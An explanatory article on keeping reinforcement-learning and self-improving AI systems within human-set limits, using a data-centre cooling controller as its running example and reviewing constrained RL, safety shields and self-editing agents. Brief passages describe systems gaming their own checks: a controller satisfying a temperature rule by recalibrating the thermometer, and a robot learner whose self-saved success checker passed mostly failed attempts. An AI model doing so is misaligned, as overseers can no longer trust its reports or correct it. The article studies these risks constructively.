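# Can self-improving neural networks and reinforcement learning make AI adaptive while keeping it within human-defined limits?

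## What it means for a learning system to stay within limits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots and building controls, and to fine-tune the large language models behind chatbots. Self-improvement is the broader practice of letting a system change itself, using its own data, judgments or code edits. Either method makes a system adaptive, meaning that its behaviour can change over time without a programmer rewriting it.

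The people who run a learning system mostly set and test its limits before learning changes it. Whether the limits still hold afterwards, and whether anyone can know that in advance, are partly mathematical questions and partly questions for experiment and operating experience.

Suppose a controller learns to keep a server room's cooling bill low, but must never let the air entering the servers exceed 27 °C. The engineering society ASHRAE recommends that ceiling, but servers do not fail just above it. In a letter to a European Commission official, ASHRAE (2025) named a Facebook data centre running at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft one in Dublin set to 35 °C. The limit is therefore a human choice that no physical law enforces. According to ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, each degree of warmer inlet air can save up to 4% on cooling. Past the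 recommended range, the servers' own fans may speed up and cancel the saving, but a controller that learns only from experience has to exceed the limit to discover this. Training for a low bill will therefore push the temperature up towards 27 °C and, unless something prevents it, past it.

### How the controller learns, and why it changes

Every five minutes, say, the controller reads the state of the room (air temperatures, server load, the weather outside) and picks an action, such as a fan speed. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network, which multiplies the readings by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. It repeats this through several layers to produce a score for each possible action. Changing the weights can change which action the same readings produce. The network contains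 no explicit rule such as "stay below 27 °C". Any tendency the policy has to avoid high temperatures is spread across its weights, which also affect the rest of its behavior.

The reward is a score for each step, here the negative of the cost of the electricity used in those five minutes. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_h \gamma^h r_h]$, where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The total matters because an action that saves money now can raise costs an hour later, as when the controller lets the room warm up just before the afternoon peak.

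Nobody tells the controller which actions are best, so it has to explore: now and then it takes an action other than the one its policy scores highest, and records what happens. From a batch of such records the learning algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight so that better actions score higher. One round of nudges is a gradient update. (An update in the wider sense is any change to a system's weights, memory, tools or code that alters its later behaviour.)

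A small change in a network's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, using DQN, a standard algorithm that scores every action and takes the top one, as it learned to play Atari games. A single gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training, when game scores had levelled off, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions. The effect dropped sharply when a linear function replaced the deep network, so it may not carry over to every learning controller.

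Because the scores stayed flat, many of those flips were probably between actions worth nearly the same. That is harmless in a game but less reassuring when the system has to stay within a temperature limit. Two cooling actions can use the same amount of electricity but leave the hottest rack at temperatures two degrees apart, and this network has learned to score only electricity.

Language models show the same spillover. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on 120 coding problems and then tested it on 1,319 school maths questions. The training methods they used for comparison changed an average of 22.43% of the maths answers, even though the coding problems didn't involve maths; their own method reduced this to 10.18%. The spillover happens because the model uses the same weights for all inputs. An accuracy score can miss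 these changes because answers that go from wrong to right offset answers that go from right to wrong, and if the two are equal in number, the score stays the same.

### Degrees of self-change

"Self-improving" systems differ greatly in how much of themselves they change. In the mildest case, a system updates its weights from new experience, but its learning method stays fixed. For example, a controller might train every night on the day's records, using a reward, an algorithm and an exploration rule that engineers chose at the start.

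A system can also train on data it generates. The controller might fit a predictive model of the room and practise on simulated afternoons. A language model might write thousands of solutions, keep the ones that pass a check, and train on those. This reduces the number of real trials needed, but if the system misjudges which attempts succeeded, it trains on those errors in the next round. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot run in which the system saved its own success checker, and 91% of the attempts the checker later passed had actually failed.

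Other systems edit what surrounds the model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates updates to a model's weights from updates to its scaffolding, meaning its prompts, memory and tools. If a language model maintained the server room's control script, it could rewrite the routine that averages the temperature sensors even if its weights were frozen. But an engineer can read a code edit line by line, which nobody can usefully do with a million changed weights.

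In recursive self-improvement, the part of the system that makes improvements must itself improve and then help make the next improvement. Luo and colleagues test for this with two comparisons. First, the knowledge a system kept from earlier repairs must make it better at designing learning procedures for new failures than it would be without that knowledge. Second, the improved part must help produce its own successor, which must outperform both the version it came from and a version that the system revised without the acquired knowledge. A controller that rewrites its training code every night but learns nothing about rewriting passes neither test. None of the robot studies they reviewed had yet isolated a gain due to recursion.

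A different distinction probably matters more for keeping a system within limits. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and separated bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from the open-ended kind, in which it also changes the standard. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. The distinction matters in the server room, where a controller can satisfy "the thermometer never reads above 27" either by cooling the room or by recalibrating the thermometer.

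### What people can limit

A limit written precisely enough for a machine to check is a specification. In the server room, people could write one about five different things:

1. Single actions or states. The inlet air never exceeds 27 °C, or the controller never switches off two chillers at once.
2. Average cost. The expected time above 27 °C stays below a daily budget. Training that maximises reward under such a budget is constrained reinforcement learning.
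3. Permissions. The controller may set fan speeds and may not touch alarm thresholds or logs.
4. Weights. New weights must fall inside a certified region, a set of values within which somebody has proved that every network meets the specification.
5. The process of change. Every proposed update must pass a check, an update gate, before it takes effect.

A ceiling on every reading permits very different behavior from a budget for average cost, though the two can look similar when written down. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing such limits. Without discounting, the average version is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_h c_h] \le \xi$, where $c_h$ is a safety cost at step $h$ and $\xi$ is the budget. Suppose the cost is 1 for each five-minute step above 27 °C and 0 otherwise, and the budget is one step a day. A policy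 that overheats the room for two hours every 24th day, and at no other time, meets this limit exactly because it uses 24 steps in 24 days.

A tight enough budget does constrain single breaches, because the probability of any breach in a day cannot exceed the expected number of breaching steps. A budget of 0.01 expected breaching steps a day therefore caps the chance of a breach that day at 1%. The strictest versions in the survey require the constrained quantity to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1, and policies that meet them usually earn less reward. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation is catastrophic, but notes that they require an accurate model and a tolerance for excess caution. Ten minutes at 27.5 °C is not catastrophic by ASHRAE's own examples, so the word "never"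 in the server-room rule reflects a choice about how much caution to accept.

Permissions work differently. A controller that writes only to its own fans can still cook the room; what the permission protects is the alarm.

Limits on how a system changes are needed because an update can make earlier safety checks invalid. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learner whose updates rescale its commands, so a bound set in the old units has to be rechecked. Similarly, an update in the server room might redefine fan command 70 from 70% of full speed to 70% of whatever maximum currently applies. The rule "never below 70" would read the same but no longer guarantee 70% of full speed. Luo and colleagues propose recording which checks ran against which versions and preventing the component that proposes updates from weakening the checks that updates must pass. They also point out that undoing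 an update restores only software, so it would not repair a damaged server.

### How sure anyone can be

The strongest assurance is a proof. For example, a theorem might show that the air never exceeds 27 °C if the servers give off at most 400 kW, the sensors err by at most half a degree, and the chillers respond within two minutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, which uses machine-checkable proofs, as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that, with the methods then available, such techniques could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. The guarantee depends entirely on the assumptions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about robots, stating that a safety guarantee can come only from what the formal statement of the problem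 already assumes.

A proof can also guarantee a probability, for instance that each step respects the limit with probability at least 0.999. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so if breaches were independent, 0.999 per step would still allow a breach on about one day in four ($0.999^{288} \approx 0.75$). A guarantee of 0.999 for the whole day is much stronger and harder to prove.

When there is no proof that a system stays within its limits, testing can provide evidence. If a system fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, and once that falls below 5%, a clean run is fair evidence that the true rate is lower than $p$. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29 clean trials are enough to support a failure rate of at most 0.10, but a rate of at most 0.001 takes 2,995, or more than eight years at one trial a day.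 Under the framework, any such claim applies only to the population, versions, time window and conditions that the tests covered. At one trial a day, a controller that updates every night therefore gets only one trial per version. Testers can instead evaluate the whole learning procedure by running it many times from the start, which in practice requires a simulator.

The weakest evidence that a system will stay within limits is that nothing has gone wrong so far, and for many trained systems this is the only evidence. A designer can add a penalty for overheating to the reward, which Brunke and colleagues class as encouraging safety, the lowest of their three levels. The penalty may work very well, but it alone doesn't prove anything about how often the system will exceed the limit.

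These strengths do not rank whole systems. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, warns that a proof about a narrow specification is not stronger than statistical evidence about a broad one. Even a flawless proof that the controller never requests a setpoint above 27 °C is weaker evidence that the servers will stay cool enough than good test data on the air that reaches them.

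### Where adaptive and bounded conflict, and where they do not

The conflict begins with exploration. The cheapest permitted way to run the room is close to 27 °C, but the controller has to collect data near that temperature before it knows how the room behaves there. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) uses data-centre cooling as a motivating case because rule-based controllers have a long record of holding temperature, while an unreliable learned policy can overheat equipment. It proposes letting the learner depart from the old rules only within a guaranteed bound.

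Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after learning has converged. A controller that keeps learning for as long as it runs may never converge, so the second kind of guarantee may never apply to it.

But learning can also reduce the cost of staying within a limit. Brunke and colleagues compare two long-standing ways to control a system that engineers only partly understand. Robust control uses one fixed controller that works for every disturbance within a stated range, while adaptive control keeps adjusting to the conditions it meets. Suppose the inlet air must stay under 27 °C, and the designers can predict its hottest temperature only to within 3 °C. A fixed controller then has to aim for 24 °C. If a month of data narrows the error to 1 °C, the controller can aim for 26 °C, which saves around 8% of the cooling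 bill at ENERGY STAR's upper figure. The system has adapted by learning more about its conditions, and it still stays within the same limit, provided the error really is no more than 1 °C.

The conflict also eases when a controller learns in a simulator or from recorded data, where its mistakes can't overheat anything, though someone still has to check the resulting policy. Engineers can also move the limit out of the policy and into a shield, a separate component that replaces any command its model predicts would push the air past 27 °C. The policy can then change freely, but safety depends on the shield and its model, so learning updates must not be able to alter either one. The shield also protects only against hazards that its model represents, so one that tracks only air temperature won't respond to a leaking coolant pipe.

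### What proofs, experiments and records can settle

Unlike a test, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, which can include updates that nobody has made yet. But a proof cannot establish that the real environment satisfies those assumptions, which is usually what engineers doubt. Proofs can also show that no method could guarantee a certain limit.

Experiments can test some of the assumptions that proofs rest on. In a simulator, a researcher can overheat the room ten thousand times, vary one thing at a time and count how often the system breaches its limits. But as Luo and colleagues note, the simulator omits some physical effects, whereas trials on real hardware include them but are few.

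Records from working systems such as cooling plants capture real heat loads and sensor faults. But they seldom include a comparison group, and safeguards hide part of the evidence. For example, an operator who steps in at 26.8 °C prevents a breach that would have exposed the controller's weakness. A year without overheating is therefore evidence about the controller, its fallback rules and its operators together, and the record alone is rarely enough to separate their effects.

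## How much adaptivity these methods add

Laboratory experiments can supply the comparison group that operating records lack. Researchers run the same system with and without the part that learns, give both versions the same tests, and attribute the difference to learning. Luo and colleagues sort the claims such a comparison might support into four levels, and evidence for one level does not establish the next. At the first level, a system performs a task better than before. At the second, something it kept (data, weights, a saved skill) helps a later learner. At the third, the learning procedure itself has changed and trains learners better than the old one, which researchers can show only by giving both procedures identical learners and budgets. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, which requires two extra comparisons.

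### Models that write their own lessons

A language model learns surprisingly little from training on a document once. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT in which the model first rewrites the document into training notes. SEAL has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A training step then adjusts a small set of added weights to fit the passage and the notes, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, which is reinforcement learning, the model writes five sets of notes for each passage, and the researchers fine-tune it to write notes like the set that raised the score most. They ran two rounds of 50 passages each on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The scores below are the percentage of questions answered correctly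 from memory.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and notes by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With one passage at a time, about half of the 14.3-point gain came from writing notes at all and the other half from learning to write better ones. With 200 passages, reinforcement learning added only 2.8 points. Still, a small model learned to write notes that served it better than those of the much larger GPT-4.1. But the reward requires someone to supply questions and answers for every passage, and scoring one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves training and testing a whole model.

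SEAL's most quoted result comes from ARC, a collection of grid puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. A model with one billion weights chose, from preset options, which rotations or flips of the examples to train on, how fast to learn, and how many passes to make. Its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% with no weight updates.

The researchers selected 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles that the base model could solve under the best settings, which is why the best human-designed settings score 100% in their comparison. With five attempts per test puzzle, 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40, and it measures how reliably the model finds settings that are known to exist. Zweiger and colleagues also note that earlier work used one configuration for every puzzle. A model could therefore do well by learning a single good configuration,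 without adapting to individual puzzles.

In the passage experiments, people still wrote the instruction that told SEAL what kind of notes to produce. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the model also writes these instructions, and each one is scored by the resulting change in accuracy. The follow-up had to use a different model because older Qwen models often failed to produce usable output, so writing the instructions seems to be harder for a model than writing the notes.

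*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written questions as well. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the true output. As solver, it must supply whichever part is withheld: the output, an input that would give a stated output, or the program itself from examples. Python then checks the answer.

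The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If $\bar{r}$ is its success rate over several tries at a task, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight tries, and no reward for a task that the solver always or never completes. Badly formatted responses incur a penalty. As the solver improves, tasks that used to be hard stop producing a reward, which creates an incentive to propose harder ones.

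This loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the loop contained only coding tasks.

"Zero data" describes only this stage, since the model had already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. How much the loop adds depends heavily on the model it starts with. Zhao and colleagues found gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Llama 3.1-8B, from a different family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method with human-chosen problems. It also occasionally produced worrying chains of thought. Self-play raised the maths score of the general-purpose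 Qwen2.5-7B from 27.5 to 38.4, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version scores 37.0. Some of the improvement is probably ability the model already had from pretraining, which either self-play or instruction tuning can bring out.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

SEAL and Absolute Zero change a model's weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and lets a coding agent edit the program around the model. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite instead.

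The run begins with one simple agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Keeping weak variants was useful, because the line that led to the best agent included two drops in score.

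After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs on real Python projects, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses smaller tasks in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from ordinary engineering. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a string instead of a whole file, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

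Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the original agent made every edit, and progress tapered off quickly. In the other, the system kept only its latest version, and a single bad edit held back everything that followed.

Much of the gain carried over to other models, even though the same benchmark guided the search and supplied the headline score, which would normally suggest some overfitting. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original agent scored 19.0%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%, so the value of the same code depends a lot on the model that uses it. The search was slow and expensive, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

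The design assumes that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. This seems plausible because both are coding tasks, but in tests of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system reviewed by Luo and colleagues, an agent's own score correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with the quality of its descendants. Outside coding, there is little reason to expect any link, because getting better at judging research papers, for example, doesn't in itself make an agent better at editing software.

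*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program that can rewrite both. In one experiment, the agent wrote a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, a simulator trained the robot with it, and the robot's performance became the agent's score. Agents practised on rewards for walking and were then tested on writing one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

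Over five runs, the median score on that test rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With the editing part frozen at its original version, it reached 0.213. This gap is fairly direct evidence that improving the editor helps raise the score. However, a Darwin Gödel Machine with editing instructions that people had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 0.348, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.372.

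Hyperagents' score for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, but this gain should be discounted more heavily. The starting agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format. Always guessing the more common verdict would score at least 0.5.

A transfer test came closest to recursion. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their editing parts, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad maths solutions. The score rose by 0.630, while the original editor produced no median gain in the same number of rounds. Transferring only the editing part gave 0.620, so the useful knowledge was in that part rather than in the part that did the task. But the starting score was again zero because of formatting. When the researchers let systems keep rewriting their own editors for 200 rounds, most of the head start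 from earlier learning had gone by the end. The transferred systems finished at 0.640 and the fresh ones at 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues state that the study does not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other attempts to isolate this effect also found little. In AIDE², another system in the review by Luo and colleagues, an agent that had evolved through seven accepted rewrites took over directing the rewriting. It reached a final grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed director.

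### Robots that learn from their own trials

A robot's learning loop is much slower. The robot attempts a task, a person or a detector judges the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy. A person often takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the correction becomes training data.

Luo and colleagues collect many cases in which this works well on real hardware. A system called ConRFT averaged 96.3% success on eight tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of practice. Another, RL Token, raised the success rate for installing a screw from 20% to 65% within a few hours. These results are good evidence for the lowest level of adaptivity, which is better performance at a task.

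The next level, helping a later learner, needs a more careful comparison, such as the PLD experiment in the same review. Two specialist policies learned to pick up a cube, and both reached full success within two hours. Each then provided 200 successful attempts as training data for a general policy. The policy trained on one specialist's data succeeded in 30 of 30 trials, and the policy trained on the other's succeeded in 16 of 30. The better data came from a specialist that took over partway through the general policy's own attempts, so it included recoveries from the awkward positions that policy tended to reach. The other specialist's data lacked these recoveries.

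In a study the review covers, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) found that adding a robot's own attempts to its training data brought modest gains that levelled off and could reverse within two to four rounds. On two tasks, human demonstrations that started from the robot's failures helped more than randomly chosen ones. Letting the robot practise from those same positions brought no comparable benefit, since a robot that doesn't know how to recover from a bad grasp mostly collects more examples of bad grasps.

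Some robot studies reach the third rung for single parts of the learning procedure, but none has reached the top. HARBOR, which stores lessons from earlier attempts at reward design, comes close. With these lessons, it redesigned the reward for a simulated block-stacking task in 30 minutes instead of 4 hours. But it had already worked on the same task, and nobody ran it without the stored lessons as a control. Software agents can run such controls easily because a test suite scores each candidate, whereas a robot needs a round of physical trials for every entry in its history.

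### What holds adaptivity back

New learning can erase old learning because both depend on the shared weights described earlier. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. When SEAL's model trained on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell but did not collapse.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, companies freeze a large language model's weights once they release it, and its apparent memory of a user is a separate store of notes it can consult. Developers who update a model can mix old data with the new or, as SEAL does, train a small add-on and leave the main weights fixed. The add-on suits small changes better than large ones. Forgetting is a milder problem in robotics than it once looked. In simulator studies reported by Luo and colleagues, large pretrained policies forgot far less than small ones trained from scratch,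 and skills that seemed lost came back after brief retraining.

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training an image classifier on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Forgetting cannot explain the drop, since each test covered the task the network had just trained on. Over many updates, some units stop responding to any input and weights grow large, so further training changes the network less. Resetting a small fraction of the least-used units during training largely prevented the decline. In a controller meant to learn for years, this failure may go unnoticed until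 conditions change and the controller has to adapt.

The most general obstacle is the need for a reliable way to judge success. Chen and colleagues rank the methods from most to least trustworthy: proof checkers, tests that run code, learned evaluators such as reward models, and a model's own confidence. Across the papers they survey, the strength of demonstrated self-improvement roughly follows this order, though they describe this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

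Absolute Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine work in coding, where running a program settles most questions. Robots seldom have an equivalent check. In a benchmark of 2,197 manipulation attempts reviewed by Luo and colleagues, the best of 13 vision-language models scored 0.77 at telling success from failure, where guessing scores 0.5. In the previous section's robot simulation, the run that saved a faulty success checker ended at 4.6% success, while two related runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

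Without any outside judge, progress tends to stop. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no external check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded their existing answers. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. Even a good judge is not always sufficient. The survey also reports code-training runs that used a reward tests could verify, in which scores rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

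In the survey's terms, all the gains in this section are bounded refinement rather than open-ended self-improvement. SEAL's reference answers, Absolute Zero's Python interpreter and the benchmarks behind both code-rewriting systems stay fixed while the learner changes. Even hyperagents, in their main experiments, could not edit how the system scored them or chose parents for new agents. A fixed standard makes the gains measurable, but it also limits them to what that standard rewards.

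A few projects have begun to let the evaluation standard change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in the review by Luo and colleagues, evolves its evaluators along with its agents, but promotes a new evaluator only if it beats the old one on a fixed set of known answers. In one run of each kind, its coding agent passed 82.1% of 28 held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% with frozen evaluators, a difference of two tasks. So far there is little evidence that letting the standard change adds much.

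### Whether an agent that keeps learning corrects itself

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that adaptivity could also make a system easier to keep within limits. A system that never learns from its surroundings will keep repeating a mistake, but one that keeps learning could, they suggest, recognise that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress and change course. They also propose using people's reports of how satisfied they are to adjust how the reward combines measurements such as heart rate or exam results. People could then correct a badly chosen reward step by step, before it did much damage.

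This holds only if the dissatisfaction affects the reward, because reinforcement learning gives a system no other reason to reduce the distress it recognises. Suppose technicians complain that their server room is too hot. A controller rewarded only for low electricity bills might learn to predict those complaints as accurately as it predicts the weather and still keep the room hot, because the complaints don't change its reward.

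Silver and Sutton's proposal includes a path from the user to the reward, so the objection doesn't defeat it outright, but the objection does show how much depends on that path. Feedback from satisfied users carries no information about harm to other people, or about damage nobody has noticed yet, such as servers ageing faster in the heat. Chen and colleagues describe a related failure called frame lock-in, in which a loop stays stable and honest by its own measures while optimizing an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Nothing the loop records will reveal this, so a person outside it has to notice and change the reward. How well this works depends on whether the person notices in time and whether the system still allows the change.

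## Proofs that hold by restricting what the system may do

A person who has to notice a bad reward and correct it may act too late. Engineers can instead restrict the system's actions in advance and prove that those it can still take won't break the limit, or won't break it too often. Such restrictions usually rule out some harmless behaviour too. How much depends on whether they apply to an average, to single decisions or to how fast the system approaches the limit.

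### A budget for the average

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost $c$ at each step, such as the 1 for an overheated step used earlier. Training then has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

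where $d$ is the budget. Eitan Altman worked out the theory in 1999, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, review the algorithms that have grown out of it.

Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the usual method puts a price on the cost. It picks a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. Then it compares the policy's expected cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

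$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. Overspending raises the price, and underspending lowers it.

Suppose the controller can cut the cooling deeply or slightly. A deep cut saves €10 and carries a 2% chance of overheating. A slight cut saves €4 and carries a 0.1% chance. The budget is an average of 1% per decision. If overheating costs the controller less than about €316, the deep cut has the higher combined reward, so the policy always cuts deeply, overspends, and pushes the price up. Above €316 it always cuts slightly, and the price falls again. Neither habit is the best the budget allows. The best policy randomises, choosing the deep cut with a probability $p$ that uses up the budget exactly:

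$$0.02\,p + 0.001\,(1-p) = 0.01, \qquad p = \tfrac{9}{19} \approx 0.47.$$

It cuts deeply about 47% of the time and saves €6.84 per decision on average. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomising for problems with several constraints, but one constraint is enough here.

For a small problem with known probabilities, a standard linear program finds the best policy, which provably meets the cost budget. This works because total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of the program's unknowns, which are the shares of time that the policy spends taking each action in each state.

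A controller that learns from experience has no such list of probabilities. It adjusts the policy and the penalty together, using estimates, and it often has to exceed its limit before the penalty rises. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note that these methods often work well but cannot provably guarantee safety at any time. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often the methods exceed their limits. Even an exact solution applies to only one policy, and the next update produces a different one.

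### Blocking single decisions

To decide which of the policy's actions to replace, a shield needs a number for how dangerous each one is. For each state $s$, let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there, meaning the probability if the system behaves as carefully as possible from then on. $V$ equals 1 in states that are already unsafe. Everywhere else,

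$$V(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

An algorithm can set $V$ to 0 in all the other states and apply this equation repeatedly until the values converge. They approach their true values from below, so stopping early understates the danger. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses variants that produce an upper bound. The danger of a single action is then $Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$, and the shield blocks any action whose $Q$ exceeds a threshold.

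The server room's 2% and 0.1% could arise if a surge in server load follows one decision in ten. If even full cooling fails to contain a fifth of the surges after a deep cut in cooling, the risk is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$. If it fails to contain one surge in a hundred after a slight cut, the risk is 0.1%. A shield with a threshold of 1% always blocks the deep cut, however much money it would save. The average budget allowed that cut on almost half of all decisions.

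Early shields used a threshold of zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) recall in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields are attractive because they make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that was already safe. But a zero threshold blocks any action with even a tiny probability of leading to harm if a safer one exists, so it would ban both cuts in this server room.

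### From one decision to a whole run

Like the earlier guarantee of 0.999 per step, a threshold for each decision does not limit the risk of a whole run. If a policy takes a 1% risk at each of 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one overheating is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Even a policy that only makes slight cuts reaches 9.5%. The problem is that $V$ describes a system that behaves as carefully as possible after the current decision, and a policy that takes the largest permitted risk every time does not behave that way.

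Tightening the threshold to 0.01% would keep the combined probability of 100 such risks to at most 1%, whether or not they are independent. But it would also ban the slight cut, so the controller could no longer save anything. A better shield would track the total risk over the whole run. With a limit of 1%, it could allow ten slight cuts and then no more.

Heck and colleagues (May 2026) studied what such an account can achieve. They began with an existing kind of shield that blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount. On a simulated power-management task with a 1% risk limit for the whole run, one such shield allowed every action, and the policy reached a bad state 47.9% of the time.

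They also proved that no shield can have both attractive properties when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. In an adapted version of their example, an afternoon is equally likely to be humid or dry, and each kind of afternoon offers one reckless action that is certain to overheat the room. The limit on the chance of overheating is 50% for the whole day. A policy that is reckless only on humid afternoons meets this limit, as does one that is reckless only on dry afternoons, but a policy that is reckless on both overheats the room every day.

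Suppose the afternoon is humid and the policy proposes the reckless action. The limit on probability covers all the ways the day could have gone, but the shield has data on only one of them, so it cannot tell what the policy would have done on a dry afternoon. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action, and by the same reasoning allows the reckless action on dry afternoons too, it lets through the policy that always overheats.

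Heck and colleagues tried several ways of filling the gap. Their pessimistic shield assumes the policy took the worst possible actions on the paths not followed. This is safe, but in their tests it was about as restrictive as a zero threshold. Their optimistic shield assumes the best possible actions instead, so it never blocks a safe policy but can let an unsafe one through.

Heck and colleagues' better answer is to decide in advance where the system may take risks, for instance on humid afternoons but never on dry ones. They call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would break its guarantee. Saturated shields always exist, but the proof doesn't show how to find one, so they work towards one from logged decisions. They start with the zero-threshold shield and consider one decision at a time. An algorithm computes the worst risk over a whole run if the shield also allowed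 that decision, and keeps the addition only if the risk stays within the limit.

The procedure can also run while the system is working, as long as it changes the shield only between runs. If it changes the shield during a run, the guarantee no longer holds, even if every version of the shield is safe on its own. In the weather example, the procedure would allow the humid gamble on a humid afternoon and the dry gamble on a dry one, and the room would overheat either way.

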